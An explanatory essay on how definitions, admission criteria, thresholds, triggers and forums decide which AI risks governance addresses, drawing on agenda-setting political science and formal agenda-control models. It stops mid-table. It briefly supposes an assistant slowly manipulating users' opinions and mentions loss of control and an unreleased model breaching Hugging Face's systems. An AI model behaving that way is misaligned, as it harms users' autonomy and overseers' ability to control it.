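# How agenda-setting and framing rules decide which AI risks are governed

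## What an agenda is in AI governance, and where a risk can drop out

AI governance consists of the laws, public institutions, technical standards and company policies through which people try to keep AI systems from doing harm. No part of it covers every harm. Each law or policy contains a rule about which risks count, and people apply it before they compare remedies or spend money on them.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is a catalogue of AI safety risks for India's digital public goods, the shared digital systems on which many of the country's public services run. Its definition of a safety risk covers only harms that a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate. Caste bias in a lending model qualifies, because more representative training data could reduce it. The catalogue leaves out cognitive atrophy (the weakening of people's own thinking as they hand it over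 to machines), labour-market disruption and digital addiction because they "cannot be solved through technical iteration alone". Aggarwal and colleagues count these among the gravest threats that AI poses, but their definition does not take the size of a harm into account.

A scope rule is a definition, criterion, list, threshold or trigger that determines whether anyone considers a risk. A trigger is the event or finding that makes a duty apply, such as the release of a model or a score on a capability test.

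A scope rule limits what can reach an agenda, the set of problems that a body with power to act is actually considering. The political scientist John Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, described these as the problems to which officials are "paying some serious attention". In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) distinguished this agenda from the broader range of controversies that a political community regards as legitimate public concerns. People can argue publicly about job losses from AI for years without any regulator taking up the issue. Cobb and Elder thought that institutions would always lag behind public concern to some extent, partly because decision-makers give priority to older items. Some exclusion is unavoidable in any case because governments have too little attention and money to address every problem, which is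 the starting point of Signé's (2026) *From agenda setting to policy adoption*.

Framing often comes before the rule that excludes a risk. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Aggarwal and colleagues frame AI safety risks as design flaws. If the cause lies in the design, the remedy is a better design, and this framing easily leads to a rule that excludes whatever a better design cannot fix. But they do not apply such a rule consistently. Their table of risks includes overreliance on AI and rising unemployment, and a later passage excludes economy-wide job losses for a different reason, that nobody can yet verify them in present deployments.

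### The laws, institutions and company policies

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that applies across sectors. It sorts AI systems into tiers, from prohibited uses down to minimal risk. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, which are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A code of practice describes how these providers can meet their duties.

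California and New York have passed frontier-AI laws, which apply to developers of the most capable models. The central term in these laws is catastrophic risk, which means a risk of harm above a stated number of casualties or amount of damage.

National AI institutes test models and develop methods for testing them. The two best known, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are not regulators. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

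Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write the technical documents that companies follow to show they manage risk properly. NIST publishes a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The criteria and categories below come from the April 2025 edition. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

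### Six points at which a risk can drop out

An AI assistant that millions of people consult every day could gradually manipulate their opinions if its answers on contested questions leaned slightly one way. Even if no single answer were false, after two years many users could hold views they would not otherwise hold. Such a risk can drop off the agenda at the definition of safety, the admission criteria, the list of named risks, the severity threshold, the trigger, or the choice of forum.

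**The definition of safety** determines which problems the field covers, and people who work on AI don't agree on one. In system safety engineering, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University takes this view and illustrates it with Hurricane Katrina. After the levee broke, recovery efforts focused on a $14.5 billion flood control system, although hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. An engineer who takes this view would readily count slow manipulation as a safety problem, because it arises from the assistant together with its users' habits and the lack of other sources.

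*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes "trust and safety", by contrast, as the discipline that protects users of online platforms from harmful actors, behaviour and content, though the discipline has lately paid more attention to design. A reviewer looking for harmful content would probably pass every one of the assistant's answers.

A third tradition studies catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) as a threat to human existence. Researchers in this tradition care about shifts in opinion that lead to something like a permanent loss of human control, and leave other shifts to other researchers.

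A single word in a definition can exclude a risk, just as a tradition can. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm. If the assistant's owner slanted its answers on purpose, the harm is intended and falls outside the definition. Someone also has to choose whose harm counts, which François and colleagues illustrate with cars. A safety standard may protect only the driver, or also small children in the back, or also pedestrians, and people can disagree about whether exhaust fumes are a matter of car safety.

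Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a wide definition to end the dispute: research is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They observe that many researchers would accept this definition but act on a narrower one. Their evidence is quotations from papers and organisations' self-descriptions, which show how insiders talk but do not measure how much work went undone as a result. They also show that a narrow definition can exclude work on catastrophic risks. If AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, it does not include theoretical work on why advanced systems might seek power, or proposals to license the largest models. Even the wide definition has limits, since they concede that questions about power and legitimacy do not translate naturally into the language of harm. If a company steers a user towards new opinions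 and he is happy with them, he may have suffered no measurable harm, and the complaint would be that the company had no right to steer him.

**Admission criteria** are the tests a risk must pass to be covered by a particular policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual manipulation of opinion is plausible, but it is hard to measure, and since newspapers have slanted opinion for centuries, a sceptic could deny that it is new. It is not instantaneous, so it would meet the last criterion only if the shift in opinion could not be undone.

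Staff work from **the list of named risks**. OpenAI's Tracked Categories, the capability areas with thresholds and required safeguards, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the list follows directly from the criteria. One developer that it rates has criteria very similar to OpenAI's but leaves out AI research and development, which OpenAI tracks. So manipulation could meet every criterion and still be left off the list.

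**The severity threshold** separates risks that require action from risks that people merely note. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk assessment as a way both to rank risks and to determine whether they cross such a threshold. The US state laws define the threshold by casualties and damage, and a drift in opinion causes no deaths or measurable financial loss.

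**The trigger** determines when someone must look for a risk. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The manipulation in the example builds up after release, across months of conversation, when no review is due. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most deployment settings, so it could in principle detect a slow effect there if someone has set up the monitoring to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the use of their services, which suits slow harms much better. The obligation does not cover an assistant that has fewer users or does not legally count as a platform or search engine.

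**The choice of forum** determines which body considers a risk, and with what powers and expertise. A media regulator, for example, may understand slant well but have no authority over chatbots. Cobb and Elder give the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which got no support when it first pressed its demands on Congress and the Presidency but did much better in the courts. When the British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 before release, they relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks for weapons-related risks, cyberattack and software engineering, according to the Knight essay. Concerns about manipulation would have had no place in that evaluation.

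A risk disappears from a policy if it fails at any one of these points. It can still survive elsewhere, so its absence from one document doesn't mean that nobody is dealing with it.

### Complaints about what gets left out

One complaint is that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out harms that people already suffer. Marsh made it in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch just after the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which concentrated on "frontier" dangers. Automated systems were already making harmful decisions about welfare payments and credit scores, and workers in Kenya had labelled traumatic material for ChatGPT at $1.32 to $2 an hour. Marsh's argument is about power. He treats government attention as a resource and argues that the summit gave it to a cause that already had the backing of wealthy technologists and the interest of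 journalists. Technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, he notes, while one of the main philanthropic funds for civil society work on AI spends about €2 million a year on advocacy.

Michelle Donelan, then the responsible UK minister, had defended the summit by saying that nobody had done in-depth international work solely on the frontier. Marsh grants that studying novel risks is not wrong in itself. His financial figures show an imbalance of resources, but they do not show that attention to one kind of risk reduced attention to another, which a claim of crowding out requires. Marsh himself cites the EU AI Act, then in its final negotiations, as a law that took immediate harms seriously.

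The opposite complaint is that catastrophic risks, or slow structural ones, are left out. The developer with criteria like OpenAI's offered no justification for omitting loss of control, persuasion, or radiological and nuclear risks. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude systems that escape human oversight, arguing that such scenarios "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". That may well be true of Indian public services in February 2026. But if a harm must be observed before a risk is included, the first observation will come too late to be useful for some risks. Judgments about what is speculative can also quickly become outdated. For example, in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

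The two complaints sometimes compete for a fixed amount of attention, but they can both be true of the same field because different scope rules exclude different risks. A rule that requires sudden mass harm excludes biased welfare decisions, while one that requires documented incidents excludes loss of control. Either rule could exclude slow manipulation of opinion, which is neither sudden nor easy to document.

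### Rejected, deferred, reassigned or never considered

A risk can be missing from a list for four reasons, which deserve different reactions. People may have *rejected* it after considering it, *deferred* it until they know more, *reassigned* it to another body or policy, or *never considered* it.

Aggarwal and colleagues reject the risk of runaway AI, at least for the purposes of their catalogue. They name the risk and give a reason that a critic can dispute. OpenAI deferred the risks in its Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. These did not yet meet its criteria, and it was still developing threat models and evaluations for them. It reassigned persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning and to its investigations of misuse.

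Reassigning a risk requires someone else to take it on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its research focus without assigning them to anyone else. This is normal in a research report, which has no duty to cover everything. The same exclusion in a law or a regulator's mandate would leave a gap unless another body had both the authority and the obligation to act.

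Risks that nobody considered are the hardest to find, since they leave no record. Caste bias may be one. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that it is absent from Western taxonomies of AI risk. The most likely explanation is that the people who wrote them did not think of it, but a reader cannot tell an oversight from an unexplained rejection. Similarly, a reader can guess which of the developer's criteria loss of control failed, but cannot tell whether anyone at the company applied them to that risk before omitting it. The raters gave the developer 10% for justifying its exclusions, and asked for an explicit link between each excluded risk and the criteria it fails.

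## Political science on issues that never reach a decision

In the 1960s, political scientists trying to find out who held power in American cities ran into the problem that records don't show why an issue was never raised. If nobody in a town complains about its smoky air, the council's minutes will look the same whether the residents don't mind the smoke or something kept their complaint off the agenda.

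### Counting wins and defeats in New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by examining who got their way in actual decisions. Other researchers had relied on people's reputations for power. Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. According to the political theorist Steven Lukes's *Power* (1974, expanded 2005), Dahl established for each decision who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposal had failed. He tabulated these as successes and defeats, and considered the participants with the largest share of the successes the most influential.

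He found that different people prevailed in different policy areas, so no single elite ran the city. He also thought that politicians, thinking of the next election, would not ignore for long anything that mattered to voters. Almost any dissatisfied group could expect to find a spokesman. This view of power as dispersed and open became known as pluralism.

The pluralists had a good reason to insist on studying open conflict. When two groups want different things and one of them wins, a researcher can infer that the loser would probably have had its way without the winner. Nelson Polsby, who defended the approach, thought direct conflict came about as close as politics can to an experimental test of power. Lukes grants that the method can produce an unflattering answer. If the same few people had won every decision in New Haven, Dahl's table would have shown it.

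But Dahl took his list of decisions from the political system he was studying. He wrote that a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a significant part of the politically active class. A factory owner whom every councillor is afraid to annoy would score nothing in Dahl's table, because nobody would propose anything he disliked and he would never have to veto a proposal or win a vote. Lukes objects that Dahl declared the system open to any dissatisfied group after studying only the groups that had got in, and not those that had tried and failed.

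Dahl notes in his book that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as respond to them, and that schools had subjected almost all adults to some indoctrination. But his scoring method gave him no way to use these observations.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

The pluralists' critics took their main idea from E. E. Schattschneider. In 1960 he argued that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilisation of bias. The term covers a community's values, rituals and procedures insofar as they regularly benefit some people at the expense of others. The beneficiaries are often a small elite, but the mobilisation of bias that opponents of the Vietnam War faced benefited the majority.

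Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a theory of power in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They accepted that people exercise power by winning decisions, but added that people also exercise it by strengthening values and procedures that limit public debate to issues harmless to themselves. Other scholars had cited the article 543 times by the time Clarence Stone (2006) wrote a retrospective on it.

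In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) tried to define non-decisions precisely enough for research. A non-decision occurs when the dominant values, the accepted rules, the existing power relations or the instruments of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects it has made a decision, and so has a council that votes to postpone the debate. In a non-decision, the ordinance never comes before the council.

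Critics replied that nobody can observe something that doesn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible, but said that a researcher can observe the latent issue and the bias that bears on it. In their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), which Lukes quotes at length, they redefined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Under this definition, a researcher can look for evidence such as a mayor's phone call or a well-timed appointment. But the definition fits less well with their own observation that defenders of the status quo may not know they have any challengers, because simply supporting the established process tends to protect those defenders.

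The 1970 definition also excludes plain neglect, because a non-decision must thwart a challenge to somebody's values or interests. If no one has thought of an issue and nobody in power would lose by it, the issue is missing from the agenda but hasn't been suppressed.

### The forms of non-decision

Bachrach and Baratz thought that researchers used the word "power" too loosely, and they distinguished it from related concepts with the example of an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger stops because he fears being shot, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a soldier who believes that people should obey sentries, he is responding to authority, and the gun is irrelevant. If he rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force and failed to get compliance. A person who complies out of esteem for someone, without any threat, is under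 influence. A person who complies without realising that anyone wanted something from him has been manipulated. A stranger who halts looks the same whatever his reason, so a researcher has to find out why he stopped.

Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of unsigned study notes on a later book in this tradition, lists six ways of producing a non-decision: force, threats, co-optation, the use of existing rules, the creation of new ones, and anticipated reactions.

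Force removes a demand by removing the people who make it, as when a sheriff jails the organisers of a march. It can also backfire. Bachrach and Baratz cite the Nazi practice of killing civilian hostages in occupied countries, which stiffened resistance.

Threats take less effort, but they work only if the person threatened understands what the other side wants, sees the sanction as a loss, minds that loss more than giving up their own demand, and believes the threat is serious. Black protesters who sat in at segregated establishments in the American South knew they might get hurt but cared more about their cause, so the threat failed.

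Co-optation gives people a place in the process without giving them what they asked for. Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 case study of Baltimore describes how the mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments, setting up task forces to defuse the issue of poverty, and supporting some welfare measures.

Opponents can stop a demand without discussing its merits by invoking an existing rule. They might say that a petition came too late or belongs before another committee. In the simplest form of gatekeeping, a chair has a formal right to keep a bill from a vote and doesn't have to give a reason. If the existing rules don't suffice, opponents can change them. For example, a council might start requiring a thousand signatures just after a tenants' group has collected six hundred.

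In cases of anticipated reactions, people don't raise an issue because they expect opposition, so nobody has to act to block it. Bachrach and Baratz take their example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances. They also knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they decided to keep quiet, though nobody had made a decision against them.

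Anticipation can also make someone look more powerful than he is. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, all his bills will pass and he will look powerful, even though he is the one giving way.

Less visible methods of keeping an issue from reaching a decision leave less evidence. Researchers can look for witnesses to violence and check the text and date of a rule, but when people don't raise an issue because they expect to lose, the only evidence may be their own memories.

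### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz limited their analysis to cases where people have grievances. They thought a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, should presume that people agree with the way things are. They admitted that the researcher couldn't tell whether the agreement was genuine, and suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully analyse that problem.

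Lukes calls Dahl's view of power one-dimensional because it covers only decisions, and Bachrach and Baratz's view two-dimensional because it adds control of the agenda. His own three-dimensional view adds the shaping of what people want. He argues that the most effective use of power is to prevent people from having grievances at all. People may accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think it is natural or ordained by God. The mass media, ordinary upbringing and control of information can have this effect without elaborate thought control.

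Lukes also thought that Bachrach and Baratz looked too hard for individuals to blame. Their account of Baltimore mostly describes what the mayor and a few businessmen did. He thought a deeper study would explain how leaders' inactivity and the weight of political, industrial and educational institutions had kept black residents out of city politics for so long, and for much of that time kept them from even trying to enter.

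If people can want what harms them, a researcher needs some other way to tell what is good for them. Lukes identifies people's "real interests" with what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, free in particular from the influence of those who hold power over them. Because someone who claims to know other people's real interests can use the claim to justify ruling them, Lukes insists that the people themselves must identify their interests, and that claims about what they would choose need empirical support.

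By 2005 he had found mistakes in the essay. He had defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests, but power is a capacity, which its holder may never use or may use to benefit others. He had also written as if each person had a single set of interests, when everyone has several that conflict. A steelworker, for example, wants clean air but also wants the mill to stay open.

### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

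Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had equally dirty air and similar populations in the mid-twentieth century. East Chicago acted on its pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson set out to explain the delay. Lukes presents the book as a good example of how to study something that doesn't happen.

US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company. Gary also had a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no such organisation when it passed its ordinance. Crenson argued that for a long time US Steel's reputation alone kept anyone in Gary from raising the issue of air pollution. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and then did nothing for or against a law. One activist thought an open fight would have helped,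 because then "something might have been accomplished". The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, according to Crenson, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it, so a table like Dahl's would have shown no victories for the company.

Comparing two cities can't show whether employers or parties made the difference, because the cities differed in both. Crenson therefore also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about dirty air. A strong party usually made it less likely too, because clean air benefits everyone and party machines prefer benefits they can give to particular supporters. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party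 made the issue more likely to become prominent, which Crenson attributed to the party's interest in bargaining for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with a reputation for power. If the general pattern held there, the party should have helped the issue become prominent, which suggests that US Steel was responsible for the delay.

Crenson also found evidence that one issue can displace another. In cities where business and industrial development was a local concern, leaders tended to ignore dirty air. Marsh's complaint about the UK's AI Safety Summit lacked this sort of evidence, though Crenson's finding is only a correlation between cities. A city that badly needs jobs may talk more about development and less about smoke because of that need, without one topic displacing the other.

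The argument is weakest where the steelworker's interests conflict. Lukes finds it more than plausible that people in Gary would rather not be poisoned, provided they wouldn't lose their jobs because of pollution control. In a town with one dominant employer, residents could well doubt that their jobs were safe. If they kept quiet because they feared that US Steel would punish the town, their silence was an effect of its power. If cleaner furnaces would have made the mill unprofitable under any owner, residents may have made a reasonable choice between two bad options. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the controls cost and what residents believed they cost. East Chicago's example is some evidence that a steel town could afford to act.

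### Quiescence in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines why there was so little protest in Clear Fork Valley, in the coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee. Outside companies controlled the valley's land and minerals, and most of its people were poor, so one would expect a great deal of protest there.

Crenson compared cities, while Gaventa followed one valley through time. Gaventa begins with the companies' arrival and the making of a company valley, then covers the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933. He then examines issues and non-issues in local elections, and an attempt to reform the miners' own union.

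Gaventa, who had studied under Lukes, found that all three kinds of power had developed in sequence. Elites first won decisions over resources, then used the position this gave them to keep threatening issues off the agenda, and over time instilled a sense of powerlessness that led people to accept an unjust situation. These people's families had joined a revolt within living memory, so their acceptance can't be explained simply by a culture that never objected to anything.

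It is harder to show that they had stopped objecting. People may stay silent because they have lost several fights and expect to lose the next, or because they have come to think that their place in the world is natural. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people hid from researchers as well as from elites. For Scott, the puzzle is why subordinate groups so often act as if they could change their situation, even where the historical record suggests that they couldn't, rather than why they submit.

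Gaventa came to regard this as one of the most useful criticisms of his book. He returned to the subject in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2019), arguing that commentators on the region's support for Donald Trump had overlooked widespread local resistance, past and present. About 80% of voters in the valley's four counties had chosen Trump in 2016, but over the previous forty years the area had also produced two large community organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. Both began as small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled, and Gaventa adds that both grew out of activists' research documenting unequal land ownership.

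If Scott is right that people in the valley concealed their complaints, then real grievances never reached a decision, which strengthens Gaventa's original case for agenda control but weakens his case that power had changed what people wanted. The organisations' origins don't settle which account is right, because facts about land ownership may have created a grievance or given people who already had one something to organise around.

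### The infinite number of things that don't happen

Polsby objects that any event excludes an infinite number of alternatives, so the analyst has to choose which ones to study. In a single year, for example, a town council fails to ban dogs, build an opera house and abolish the police. The analyst can choose outcomes that many residents wanted and didn't get. But if residents pursued these goals openly, Polsby says, the method used in New Haven has a reasonable chance of capturing them, and the new theory is unnecessary. Or the analyst can choose outcomes that he considers important but the residents do not. He is then likely to find what his politics led him to look for, such as suppressed redistribution if he favours redistribution, or suppressed tax cuts if he is a libertarian.

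Raymond Wolfinger made the same charge of ideological convenience and added a second problem. Suppose an analyst has a theory of how people would behave if others left them alone, but they behave differently. Either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Richard Merelman, another critic, valued the pluralists because they "studied actual behavior, stressed operational definitions, and turned up evidence". A careless theory of non-decisions does not meet that standard, because its holder can explain any outcome as the work of an elite. If a group fights for a reform and loses, he can say that the elite defeated it. If nobody fights, he can say that the elite suppressed the issue, and if people say they are content, that the elite shaped their wants. Polsby had already complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to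 a class can accuse it of false consciousness whenever its members disagree with him, which means that no observation could prove the analyst wrong.

Some critics also doubted that Bachrach and Baratz's finer categories were an improvement. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) thought their approach encouraged a preoccupation with small details of political action, and recommended a simpler concept of power and more attention to context.

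### Which replies work

Lukes's most general answer to the objection is that someone may have exercised power even if this is difficult or impossible to show. That is correct, but it only entitles a researcher to keep an open mind about Gary, not to accuse US Steel of anything.

Frederick Frey, whose 1971 defence of the idea Lukes mentions with approval, offered a better answer to the problem of selection. He proposed that researchers look for surprising absences, where there are glaring inequalities in something that people in the community openly value, and those who get less of it don't try to change this. Gaventa's question about the valley has the same form. Frey's test excludes the council's failure to build an opera house, since few people had asked for one or lacked what their neighbours had. It solves the problem of the infinite list, provided that the researcher can show from people's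 own words or conduct that they value the thing in question. But the test only identifies cases to study. It doesn't explain why those who get less are silent, which may be because they are afraid, don't know about the inequality, or expect to move away next year.

Evidence of covert grievances goes further, and it fits a standard Polsby accepted. He agreed that outcomes which many people wanted and didn't get are a proper subject of study, but he then relied on people pursuing those goals openly. The school administrators in Springdale wanted something and did not pursue it. Vidich and Bensman found out why by studying the town closely, without having to decide what was good for the administrators. The method requires access to the people concerned and some candour from them, and the most frightened will be the least forthcoming. It also helps to start early, because once a cause has become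 popular, people may wrongly remember having always supported it.

Comparing cities answers Wolfinger's objection. If Crenson had been wrong to assume that people in a polluted steel town would want cleaner air, he should have found no demand for it in East Chicago either. He did find demand there, where the suspected cause of the silence in Gary was weaker. The 51-city study repeated the test on a larger scale. Such a test needs places that are alike in most respects that matter but differ in the suspected cause, and enough of them to rule out coincidence. The researcher must also identify a mechanism. Lukes asks for both grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently and an account of how the powerful party prevented it. In Gary the mechanism was US Steel's reputation, together with its refusal to take a position that others could attack.

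The pluralists could not object to a claim just because it needed a counterfactual, since their own claims needed one too. Saying that a mayor got his way over the school board implies that the board would otherwise have done something else. This is easy to establish when there is open conflict. It is harder when there is none, but Crenson's work shows that it can be done. Polsby's objection still succeeds against an analyst who merely names a missing issue and asserts that the powerful suppressed it.

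Claims that power has shaped what people want are the hardest to support, because the people concerned report no grievance and a comparison may reflect genuine differences in values. Lukes suggests watching what people do when power over them relaxes, or when they see a chance to escape it. His main example is the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often thought even its lowest members accept. Lower castes have frequently tried to rise by adopting the customs of the Brahmins, the highest caste. Lukes recognises that this is weak evidence of dissent, since people can try to rise within a hierarchy without objecting to it. The mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality, are stronger evidence. But a conversion can't show whether people already wanted equality or began to want it when they encountered the new religion, and Lukes says that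 evidence of this kind is never conclusive.

Lukes holds that a party can exercise power without knowing the effects of its actions, but only if it could have known them. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists are unaware of the danger, because they could have tested for it, but cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. On this view, ignorance does not excuse a body that overlooks a problem if it had the means to find out. To apply the test, a historian has to judge what people at the time could reasonably have discovered, which Lukes concedes is also difficult.

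## Models and laboratory tests of agenda control

Crenson and Gaventa had to work out from interviews and history what people would have wanted if nobody had held power over them. In a formal model, the theorist stipulates what everyone wants and can then calculate what one person gains from agenda control, the power to decide which proposals a group considers, in what order and under what rules. The calculation shows which rules give a person this power and how much they gain from it, though it can't show what happened in Gary.

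### One proposal and no amendments

Suppose a committee of five is deciding how broadly an AI safety law should cover risks, on a scale from 0 (no risks) to 10 (every risk that anyone has raised). The law is now at 1. The members' ideal levels are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and each member votes for whichever option is closer to their own.

If all five can make proposals, the committee will settle on 4, the median member's ideal. The members at 4, 6 and 8 prefer 4 to anything lower, and the members at 2, 3 and 4 prefer it to anything higher, so no other proposal can get more than two votes.

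Now suppose that only the member at 2 can make a proposal and nobody may amend it, which legislators call a closed rule. The others must choose between her proposal and the status quo of 1. The median member, at 4, would accept anything up to 7, which is as far from his ideal as the status quo is. But the setter proposes her own ideal of 2, and it passes unanimously because all five members are closer to 2 than to 1. The recorded vote shows no disagreement, although four of the five wanted broader coverage and a majority would have voted for twice as much.

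Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, introduced this model to explain local public spending. Their typical setter is an official such as a school superintendent, who asks voters to approve a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. An AI regulator that wanted coverage of 9 would be in a similar position if it alone could make proposals to the committee. It would propose 7, the most that the median member will accept, and win by three votes to two. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.)

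How far such a setter can go depends on the status quo. If the law covered nothing, the median member would accept anything up to 8, which is as far from his ideal of 4 as no coverage is. If the law already stood at 3, he would accept at most 5. In general, with a median ideal of *m* and a status quo of *q* below it, the setter can get up to 2*m* − *q*, so she gains a point for each point the status quo is lower. Once the law stands at 4 or higher, no majority will support an increase, so her best option is to leave it alone.

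Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if an official may impose some spending without asking them. Suppose the law covers nothing, but the regulator can raise coverage to 3 on its own authority. The fallback is then 3 instead of 0, the final level drops from 8 to 5, and four of the five members end up closer to their ideals. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal were wary of a bill then before Congress that would have required legislators to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. If legislators can't tolerate losing a programme, the agency that runs it can ask for a great deal. An AI law with an expiry date would give a similar advantage to whoever drafts the renewal.

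Romer and Rosenthal's model can be tested with school budgets in Oregon, where voters had to approve a district's budget each year if it exceeded a legal limit. The limit grew by 6% a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916. By 1978, on their simplified formula, a district with a base of $10,000 could spend about $371,000 without a vote, and one with a base of zero could spend nothing. They predicted that districts with a low base would spend more, other things being equal, because their voters faced a worse fallback if they rejected a budget. If competition between proposals pushed every budget towards the median voter's ideal, the base would make no difference. The test is well chosen because no superintendent in the 1970s could have influenced what his district spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical analysis when they published the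 model.

They also warned against assuming that the median voter always decides. The median voter does decide in the committee above, because every member dislikes a shortfall and an excess equally. With less regular preferences, the voter whose support the setter needs can change with the status quo. In their example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, the department needs the support of three different voters in turn as the old bridge gets better.

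### Amendments and the closed gate

Under an open rule, members may amend whatever the setter brings them. The member at 2 can still prevent the majority from gaining at her expense, because she also has gatekeeping power and the committee can't consider the subject unless she introduces a proposal.

If she introduces 2, somebody will move to amend it to 4, and the amendment will pass. Her preferred level is 2 points away from 4 and only 1 point away from the status quo, so she introduces nothing and coverage stays at 1. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this choice in 1983. A gatekeeper who looks ahead compares the status quo with what the full body would do to her proposal, not with the proposal itself.

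All five members, including the gatekeeper, would rather have 2 than 1, but they can't get it because the majority cannot commit to not amending. The right to amend has therefore reduced coverage from 2 to 1, although the members who hold that right wanted more coverage. But a gatekeeper whose ideal was above 2.5, the midpoint between 1 and 4, would open the gate and accept the amendment.

The gatekeeper would have doubled the law's coverage under a closed rule, but an outsider could easily conclude that she opposes any extension, because the committee holds no vote. If somebody had demanded broader coverage, keeping the gate closed would be a non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense.

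A veto at the end of the process has a different effect from a gate at the beginning. Suppose the member at 2 can't stop the committee from taking up the subject but can reject the final text. She will accept anything up to 3, which is as far from her ideal as the status quo. The others, knowing this, pass 3. She is no worse off than she was behind the closed gate, and everyone else is better off. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast 1987) likewise attributes the power of committees in the US Congress to the rules on who proposes, amends and vetoes, and in what order. It finds that the last stage, the conference that reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill, plays a surprisingly large role. Anyone studying who controlled an AI law should therefore look at who could still change or stop the text at the end, as well as who wrote the first draft.

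### A cycle among three risks

The options so far have differed only along a single scale, but risks also differ in kind. Suppose a committee of three has one place left on a list of priority risks. The candidates are bias, cyber attack and loss of control, and the members rank them as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Bias | Cyber attack | Loss of control |
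| Engineer | Cyber attack | Loss of control | Bias |
| Researcher | Loss of control | Bias | Cyber attack |

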